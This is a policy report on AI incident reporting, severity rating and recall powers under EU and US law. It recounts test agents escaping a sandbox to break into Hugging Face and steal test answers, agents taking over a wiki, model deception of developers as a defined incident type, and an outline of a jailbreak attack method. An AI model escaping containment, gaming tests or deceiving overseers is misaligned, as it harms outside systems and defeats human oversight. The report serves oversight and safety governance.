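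A first report under the Code covers what happened and when, who suffered harm, which model was involved, what evidence exists and what the provider is doing about it. The provider must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then it must also have analysed the root cause and described any related patterns in its monitoring data. It must keep the records for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must also monitor outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them.

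California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury after somebody steals a model's weights, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

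New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers must report to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The department can write further rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the department can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so developers would not have to report twice if Congress acted. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

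| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority where it occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Formally applies; little effect before 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
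| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary; in use |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | In force |
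| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first difficult case for these rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

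Arnold and Llerena doubt that any of the three state laws required a report. Only the category for deception could apply, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. It is even harder to establish whether the break-in showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer would need a full investigation to answer such questions, although the purpose of a report is to start one. California also said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

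The EU's rules worked better in this case, perhaps partly by luck. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) report that OpenAI informed the AI Office. They argue that the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be. One source of doubt is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. One of the two models in the July test was already public. If a developer had used only unreleased models, it would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

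California has another source of information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, under a provision quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reveal a dangerous trend but would be slow to reveal a particular break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed.

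### How many reports have arrived

No authority appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received under any of these rules. The Commission may not know how many incidents there have been. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. But the Commission may have been checking the companies' reports or looking for incidents below the reporting threshold.

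From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year. The state defines incidents so narrowly that the first count could well be zero, which would be little evidence of how safe the models were.

Company practice is also hard to judge from outside. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff.

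### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the AI component in a lift closes the doors too early and a passenger jumps clear, the manufacturer does not have to report this under Article 73, even if the same thing happens in thirty buildings. The draft guidance states that the Act imposes no duty to report incidents that are not serious. The reporting duty in EU medical-device law also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm.

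Leaving out near misses discards much of the available evidence. If one early closing in fifty injures somebody, an authority that received reports of every early closing could spot the fault long before one that received only reports of injuries. But it would also have to read about fifty times as many reports, most of them about minor events, and the number would depend heavily on how conscientious each building's staff were.

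The Code of Practice requires signatories to track near misses, but the AI Office does not automatically receive each one. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, observes that near misses appear nowhere in the AI Act but three times in the Code. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and near misses can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. Near misses can also appear in a later report on a serious incident, as part of a pattern. This arrangement is probably enough when the developer is diligent, but it does not help when the developer misjudges the pattern, which is when outsiders would be most useful.

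Arnold and Llerena would go further for the most capable models. They want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. To limit the burden, they suggest a short notice followed by a full report, or periodic reports for less urgent events. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the list, because events that are surprising now may become routine.

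### Liability, secrecy and publication

Companies have a reason not to report incidents, because a victim's lawyer could use the report in court. The Code of Practice includes a reassurance that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but Article 73 does not. Even a report that admits nothing can contain the dates, logs and causes that a claimant needs. The law firm act legal compares the approach to EU rules on data breaches, where notifying the regulator does not automatically lead to a penalty, but leaves open whether the approach will hold in practice.

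Whether fear of liability suppresses AI incident reports is unknown, because nobody can count the reports that companies did not send. The one well-documented case suggests that it does not. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis argues that the takeover did not clearly meet the Act's definition because nobody died, infrastructure kept running and the property damage was slight. The Commission confirmed the report on 7 September 2026 but did not say when it had arrived or which article it came under. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode for weeks before they said anything publicly. OpenAI was under so much scrutiny that it had little to lose by filing, so the case is weak evidence about incidents that no outsider has noticed.

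Large enough penalties can offset a developer's fear of lawsuits. Suppose a developer expects a report to raise its chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by five percentage points, an expected cost of $5 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the developer would save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the full fine would be $600 million, and even a 1 percent chance of it would outweigh the expected cost of the lawsuit.

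Aviation relies more on protecting people who report than on penalties. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. The case for copying this with AI is strongest for near misses, because nobody outside the company would otherwise learn of them and there is no victim whose claim could fail because of the secrecy. A promise of no blame is much harder to justify to a family after a death. Protection would also help engineers who know of a problem that their managers would rather not report.

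Publishing incident reports lets outside experts spot missing information and can warn other companies that may have the same software flaw. Arnold and Llerena cite the Hugging Face break-in, where outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly identified which facts were missing: how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received and how long detection took. Arnold and Llerena accept that developers need assurance about trade secrets, and suggest that laws could allow anonymised, aggregated reports. But they criticise restrictions in some state laws that stop agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, because a state office with limited authority may be unable to act on the information alone.

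For recalls, the product's name is the most important detail in a report. A hospital that reads in an annual summary that "one triage system" delayed treatment cannot tell whether it should switch off its own. A confidential report can still lead to a recall, but only if the authority that receives it investigates and acts, or warns the deployers itself. If it does neither, and the software harmed a patient at one of 400 hospitals, the other 399 will go on using it. It would be reasonable to keep staff identities and the details of near misses confidential, and to publish the product, version and type of fault once serious harm is likely.

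*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that proposals for incident reporting make different and sometimes conflicting design choices and pursue different policy goals. For example, a system built to punish violations needs names and evidence, but learning from mistakes requires many candid reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts how California sorts incoming incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's system for years. It urges the state to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

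Authorities would also learn more if they described incidents in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for recording an AI incident. It distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system causes harm, from a hazard, in which it could. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align with the framework where possible. The framework does not require anyone to report, but it could help authorities in Paris and Sacramento recognise that two reports concern the same model, provided they were allowed to share them.

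## Judging whether the evidence justifies a recall

An incident report usually establishes that someone was harmed while an AI system was in use, but it rarely proves that the system was at fault. A company that recalled a system after every report would take many useful tools away from people who depend on them. Before acting, the provider or authority has to estimate how likely the system is to have caused the harm, and how much harm would follow from each possible response.

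### Finding the cause

Suppose twelve hospitals report late treatment of sepsis soon after the triage company ships version 5. The ranking model may have a fault. The hospitals may have set the tool up badly, for example by connecting it to a records system that sends vital signs from the patient's previous visit. Nurses may be using a tool meant for adults on children. Or the timing may be a coincidence, and the delays may have come from a wave of flu that filled the waiting rooms.

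These explanations would produce different patterns in the data. If the model is the cause, delays should rise at hospitals that installed version 5 but not at those that postponed it. A configuration error would mainly affect hospitals with the same records system, and misuse would mainly affect children. Flu would also lengthen waits at hospitals still running version 4, which makes those hospitals a useful comparison group. A provider that hosts the tool and switches all 400 hospitals on the same day has no such group, which is one more reason to release new versions in stages.

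Software also allows a test that few other products do. The company can run the stored vital signs of the patients who were seen late through both versions. If version 4 puts them near the front of the queue and version 5 puts them near the back, the update changed the ranking. The company would still have to check whether the nurses followed the new ranking.

When a product is built on another company's model, both the product and the model need testing. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends testing the two separately to locate a failure and choose the right remedy. The brief concerns failures in languages other than English, but the advice applies more widely. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the model on its own does too,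 the model's developer probably has to fix it. If only the chatbot does, the fault is more likely to be in the pharmacy's instructions to the model or in the documents the chatbot looks up.

An incident can have more than one cause. If a hospital sends old vital signs to an AI tool, the hospital has made a mistake, but the provider could have made the tool reject readings dated last year. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission defines a malfunction to include any failure to perform as described in the technical documentation, during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A configuration error therefore doesn't clear the provider if the provider should have foreseen it.

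Failures of language models are particularly hard to reproduce. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If the dangerous answer appears on average once in 200 attempts, an engineer who repeats the prompt 50 times has a 78 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The engineer would need about 600 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A company's statement that it could not reproduce a failure is therefore of little use unless it includes the number of attempts.

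The system may also have changed since the incident. The provider may have updated the model, its filters or the hidden instructions that accompany each request. A web page the model consulted may have changed, and the user's earlier conversations may have influenced the answer. To reconstruct the failure, an investigator needs the exact version and settings and everything the model received as input. If the product called another company's model, that company may have retired the version it used.

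Investigators will therefore often have to work with a probability. Suppose that one in ten of the triage company's past updates introduced a fault of this size, and that the pattern of delays in March is four times as likely if version 5 has such a fault as if it doesn't. The odds of a fault then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.3.

### Fixing the system without destroying the evidence

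Once the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, Article 73(6), in the European Commission's online text, will require a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

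Suppose a hiring tool starts to reject nearly all women. The provider's engineers will want to retrain the model and see whether the rejections stop. That would protect the next applicants, but it could also overwrite the model that investigators need to examine. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "altering" broadly, including software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. A rollback would probably count too.

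The conflict is less serious than it looks, because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission. It could send a notice and change the tool on the same day. The Article restricts only investigations, so a pure repair might not need a notice, although the draft guidance extends the requirement to any change that could hinder the assessment. The paragraph may also leave a loophole because it governs what happens after the report, so a provider that altered the tool first and reported on day 15 could argue that it had complied. An authority could reply that this would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the wording does not clearly settle the point.

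Both demands are easier to meet with software than with a crashed car, because the provider can copy the whole system before changing it. The copy has to include the model's parameters, filters, hidden instructions, settings and logs. Disabling the system is usually safer for the evidence than patching it, since nothing inside it needs to change. Evidence is less secure with deployers, because Article 73(6) applies to the provider, and a company that reinstalls a faulty hiring tool on its own machines can erase useful traces before anyone asks for them.

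### Three ways to rate severity

EU authorities that police ordinary consumer products start with an injury scenario, the steps leading from the hazard to the injury. They estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities together. They then rate the injury's severity from 1 (treatable with first aid) to 4 (death or lasting severe disability) and use a table to find the risk level for that probability and severity. A fatal injury with a probability above 1 in 10,000 over the product's life is a "serious" risk, the highest of four levels, while one below 1 in a million is "low".

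This method suits a toaster that one household uses, but it can give contradictory answers for shared software. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 emergency patients has sepsis without fever, that version 5 leads to serious injury in 1 in 20 of them, and that 1 in 100 of those injuries is fatal. The chance that the tool causes a death in any one emergency visit is then 1 in 2 million, a low risk. But one hospital sees about 180 patients with sepsis and no fever in five years, so the chance that its copy causes at least one death in that time is about 9 percent, a serious risk. An assessor has to decide whether "the product" means one patient's encounter with the tool or the hospital's copy of it. The copy seems the better choice, because a recall would remove the copy.

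The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies more on expert judgement. In a health hazard evaluation, its specialists consider whether the product has already injured anyone, who is at greatest risk, how serious and how likely the harm is, and whether its consequences would be immediate or long-term. They do not combine the answers with a formula. The agency then assigns one of three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health, Class II means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means that harm is unlikely. This method can take into account that septic patients are fragile, but two panels may class the same fault differently.

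Neither method works well for jailbreaks, where the harm depends on what an attacker does with the model. Anthropic began drafting a separate scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the US government's order of June 2026 against two of its models, and outlined it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A fuller draft, which Anthropic published when it restored the model, scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

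- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as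 an example of CJS-4, and one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

Because the levels are roughly exponential, adding the scores works like multiplying the underlying quantities, much as EU assessors multiply probabilities. Multiplying makes sense because a technique that nobody can find does no harm, however powerful it is. A more serious concern than the adding is that a rating can go out of date overnight. A technique known only to one trusted researcher scores zero for discoverability until somebody posts it online.

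Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Experience with CVSS suggests some caution, because its base score measures how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it. A team that fixes flaws strictly in order of base score can spend weeks on ones that no attacker uses.

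*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a rival proposal with four criteria: universality, depth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The notable addition is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single reply from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own.

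The most recent such scale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's, so the large developers seem to be converging. The scale is still a proposal, and no government has to accept a developer's rating.

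| Scale | What it rates | What raises the rating | Levels, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product-safety assessment | Danger to a user over the product's life | Severity and probability of injury | Low, medium, high, serious |
| FDA health hazard evaluation | Danger from a product that may need recalling | Seriousness, likelihood, past injuries, vulnerable patients | Class III, II, I |
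| Anthropic's jailbreak draft | Danger from one way around a model's safeguards | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |

All three scales rate the danger of taking no action but omit the harm a recall could do, which can be large when people depend on the product.

### A decision with numbers

The triage company's 400 hospitals together see about 40 patients a day who have sepsis without fever. If version 5 is at fault, 1 in 20 of these patients is seriously injured, or 2 a day. The company puts the probability of a fault at 0.3, so leaving the tool on causes an expected 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 serious injuries a day.

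If the company disables the tool, nurses have to rank patients by hand. They do this slightly worse than a tool without the fault would, which causes 0.2 injuries a day whether or not version 5 has the fault. The company could also add a filter that sends every patient with a possible infection straight to a doctor. This prevents 90 percent of the harm from the fault, leaving 0.06 injuries a day, but it also takes doctors away from other patients, which causes another 0.02. The total of 0.08 injuries a day is the lowest of the three options.

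The ranking changes with the probability that the tool is at fault.

| Probability of a fault | Leave on | Disable | Filter | Fewest injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.022 | Leave on |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | Filter |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Filter |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.21 | Disable |

The filter is the best option if the probability of a fault is anywhere between about 0.011 and 0.9, so the company can choose it without agreeing on the exact figure. Without a filter, disabling the tool is better than leaving it on only if that probability exceeds 0.1, and two reasonable engineers could easily disagree about whether it does.

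Changes in other inputs can also reverse the ranking. At a probability of 0.3, disabling is better than the filter if the filter stops less than 70 percent of the harm, if the filter's side effects cause more than 0.14 injuries a day, if a faulty version 5 would cause more than 6 injuries a day, or if the hospitals' fallback causes fewer than 0.08 injuries a day. Spending money on a better fallback therefore makes a later recall easier to justify.

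The filter's effectiveness is probably the easiest input to overestimate, because a company usually tests a filter against the failures it already knows about. When Anthropic trained a filter against the jailbreak that had led to the government's order, the filter blocked that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but a variation might get through more often. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

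### When to wait for more evidence

The need for more data justifies an investigation, but it often doesn't justify leaving a system running unchanged in the meantime. The triage company can add the filter today and keep it in place while it investigates. If the investigation clears version 5, the company removes the filter, and expected injuries fall to zero. If it confirms the fault, the company disables the tool and accepts 0.2 injuries a day. Given a 0.3 chance that the fault is confirmed, the expected rate after the investigation is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 injuries a day, compared with 0.08 if the company keeps the filter forever.

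Leaving the tool on without a filter for five days while the company investigates would add 2.6 expected injuries. Even compared with never investigating, a definitive answer that prevents 0.02 injuries a day would need 130 days to offset those injuries.

The case for waiting is stronger when no filter exists and the fault appears only in live use. Leaving the tool on then causes 0.4 more injuries a day than disabling it. Finding out for certain whether the tool is safe would prevent 0.14 injuries a day, because there is a 70 percent chance that the company could turn it back on. Five days of live testing would cause 2 additional injuries, which the injuries prevented afterward would offset in about two weeks. This could be worthwhile for a tool that will be used for years, but not for one that the company plans to replace next week. The company could also leave the tool on at only 40 hospitals,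 which would cut the additional injuries per day by nine tenths, but testing would take longer.

Evidence arrives faster when hospitals report a larger share of injuries. If they noticed and reported every injury on the day it happened, one day without extra injuries would lower the probability of a fault from 0.3 to about 0.05. If they reported only one injury in ten, a day without reports would lower it only to 0.26. A week without reports would bring it just under 0.1, below which leaving the tool on is better than disabling it. The expected number of injuries during that week would be 4.2.

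A company may also weigh these outcomes differently from patients, because it loses revenue when it disables the tool but does not suffer the injuries. Article 20 partly corrects for this by setting a low threshold for action. If the suspected fault would breach the Act, a 0.3 probability that the fault exists would plausibly count as "reason to consider" the tool in breach, though the Act sets no numerical threshold.

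### Does it matter that rival products are just as dangerous?

Companies sometimes argue against a recall by saying that competing products can do the same harm. Anthropic made this argument about Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that many weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit code. It concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

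Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, ran the tests itself, and made five of the eight models. But other laboratories could repeat the comparison, and the reasoning behind it is sound for misuse. An attacker who loses access to one model will use another, while the people who used it to repair software lose a good tool.

This reasoning is part of how the draft severity scale defines capability gain. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

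The main objection to the comparison is that it lets the accepted level of danger rise over time, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep". If each new model may be 10 percent more dangerous than the models already on sale, the accepted danger can grow to 2.6 times its original level after ten rounds of releases, although no single release looks alarming. The Forum also notes that a fixed limit is clear and consistent but can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it leaves open the choice between the two approaches.

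Comparing a model with its weakest rival can also reward developers who neglect safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models for safety, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. If the two weaker models set the baseline, a serious failure at Anthropic or OpenAI might not count as an added risk, provided the models were equally capable. FAR.AI instead proposes holding companies to a minimum standard of good industry practice, based on defences that other developers already use.

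Ordinary product law gives little weight to rival products. Under the EU's general product-safety rules, the existence of a safer product does not by itself make another one dangerous, and authorities judge each product against a high general level of protection. A maker of flammable pyjamas could hardly defend itself by pointing out that other pyjamas are equally flammable. The same should hold when an AI system harms people by malfunctioning. Even if a competitor's tool has the same fault, removing version 5 protects its patients unless the hospitals switch to that tool.

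When the concern is misuse, comparing a model with its rivals helps determine whether recalling it alone would help, but does not show that it is safe. If ten models offer attackers the same dangerous capability, each developer can truthfully argue that removing its own model would achieve nothing, but an authority that could restrict all ten at once would have good reason to ignore that argument.

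### Should anyone act before somebody is hurt?

When the government acted, nobody had reported an attack that used the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about what had happened. CNAS recounts that Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner".

Product-safety methods allow authorities to act before anyone is injured. EU assessors estimate the probability of a scenario that may never have happened, and the FDA's specialists treat past injuries as only one consideration. Waiting for a victim would be especially hard to defend for AI risks involving power grids or biological weapons, because the first incident could be enormous.

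Attackers may also find a weakness soon after testers do. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a defence had undergone about 1,700 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute had a stronger attack method, which adds random distortions to forbidden prompts until some get through, uses the share that succeed to improve the attack text, and then gradually removes the distortions. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

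One argument against early action is that every model has weaknesses. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle. If one successful demonstration were enough for a recall, no advanced model could stay on the market. Frequent shutdowns could also make companies less willing to invite outside testers, since any finding might lead to a recall.

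Leaving the decision to developers also has problems. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models and choose a response in proportion to the risk. The options range from a patch, to restricting access to users with a verified identity, to ending public access.

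Whether a shutdown is proportionate depends largely on how soon somebody could use the weakness. Suppose a jailbreak takes ten days to fix, and disabling the model in the meantime would cause two injuries because users lose a protective tool. If attackers have a 1 percent chance each day of finding and using the jailbreak, the chance of an attack before the fix is about 10 percent, and a shutdown is worthwhile only if an attack would injure more than about 20 people. If the technique is already circulating online and the daily chance is 20 percent, a shutdown is worthwhile even if an attack would injure only three people.

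## Who can order an AI system off the market

A provider can switch off its own system if it thinks the system is too dangerous. If the provider disagrees or does nothing, removal depends on whether a public authority has the legal power to overrule it. EU law gives that power to national authorities and to the AI Office, although much of it will have little to apply to until December 2027. In the United States, several agencies can recall particular kinds of product, but none has an express power to recall a general-purpose model. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used an export law to bring about the shutdown of two such models.

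### From report to order in the EU

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, the provider has the first duty to act. If a high-risk system seems to breach the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the market surveillance authority of the breach and of any action it has taken. The provider does not need the authority's approval before acting, so many recalls under the Act will probably start as company decisions.

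Under Article 73(8), a serious-incident report starts a separate seven-day deadline for the authority to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Article 19 requires authorities to ensure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk, or that its supply is prohibited. They must base the decision on an assessment of the hazard and its likelihood.

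Seven days is very little time for that assessment, especially as the provider's report may be incomplete. The most workable reading is that the authority has a week to decide whether the danger calls for urgent action, and can leave other cases to the slower procedure in Article 79.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority must evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. That reason can come from an incident report, a complaint or a researcher's finding. If the evaluation shows a breach of the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets. That period cannot exceed 15 working days, or any shorter limit set by other product law.

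If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority takes provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It must notify the Commission and the other EU countries, which normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If somebody does, the Commission decides, usually within six months of the notification.

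Suppose that in 2028 a hiring tool starts rejecting nearly all women. The provider reports this 15 days after learning of it, and the authority then evaluates the tool for 30 days, which is a guess because Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. The authority then allows the full 15 working days, or three weeks, for corrective action. Employers could still be using the tool 66 days after the provider learned of the problem, unless they suspended it themselves or the authority took urgent measures.

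Article 82 also lets an authority require a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it meets every requirement. This matters because an AI tool can pass all its tests and then fail on patients or applicants the tests did not include.

Under the 2019 regulation, an authority must state the exact grounds for an order and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

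### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Office acts in place of national authorities for AI systems it supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union extended this supervision to systems built on a model from the same corporate group, but left several sensitive areas to national authorities, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

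Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, including the power to order a recall. The Office can also inspect a company's premises and demand access to a system. It must notify a country's authority before having a system withdrawn or recalled there, and it must send the company its preliminary findings before formally declaring a breach.

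A company that ignores an order faces periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day. The Office can instead accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the case.

A national authority that suspects a problem with a system the Office supervises can only ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, even if the system is harming people in the meantime.

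Article 93 covers general-purpose models themselves. It lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the article requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for this more drastic step.

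Most of these powers formally apply already, but the postponement of the high-risk rules limits what authorities can enforce with them.

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from | Practical use in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None yet |
| Article 73(8), with Article 19 of the 2019 regulation | National authority | 2 August 2026 | Very little, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet |
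| Article 79 | National authority | 2 August 2026 | Prohibited practices and transparency duties |
| Articles 75 and 75a | AI Office | 2 August 2026 | The same, for the systems it supervises |
| Article 93 | Commission | 2 August 2026 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |

The newest prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. An app made to undress people in photographs is therefore an obvious candidate for an early removal order. The powers are only four months old, and authorities have not yet used them in any widely reported order to remove an AI system.

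European authorities have restricted AI systems under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority then published a list of changes it wanted, including age checks and better information for users. OpenAI restored the service after about four weeks.

### Recall powers in the United States

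Three US agencies have strong recall powers in their own sectors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it for free. If a medical device would probably cause serious harm or death, the Food and Drug Administration can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The agency can extend the order to a recall after offering the company a hearing. After a hearing, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to repair, replace or refund a product that presents a substantial hazard.

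Whether these powers apply depends on what the product is. If a language model helps to steer a car, vehicle law covers the car. If someone uses the same model in a web browser to learn how to attack a power company, none of the three agencies clearly has jurisdiction. The consumer-product law was written for physical goods, and an agency that applied it to an online chatbot would risk a lawsuit.

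The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most sectors. In 2023 it secured a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance, and in other settlements it has required companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data. But its cases usually follow long investigations, so they are a poor substitute for an emergency recall.

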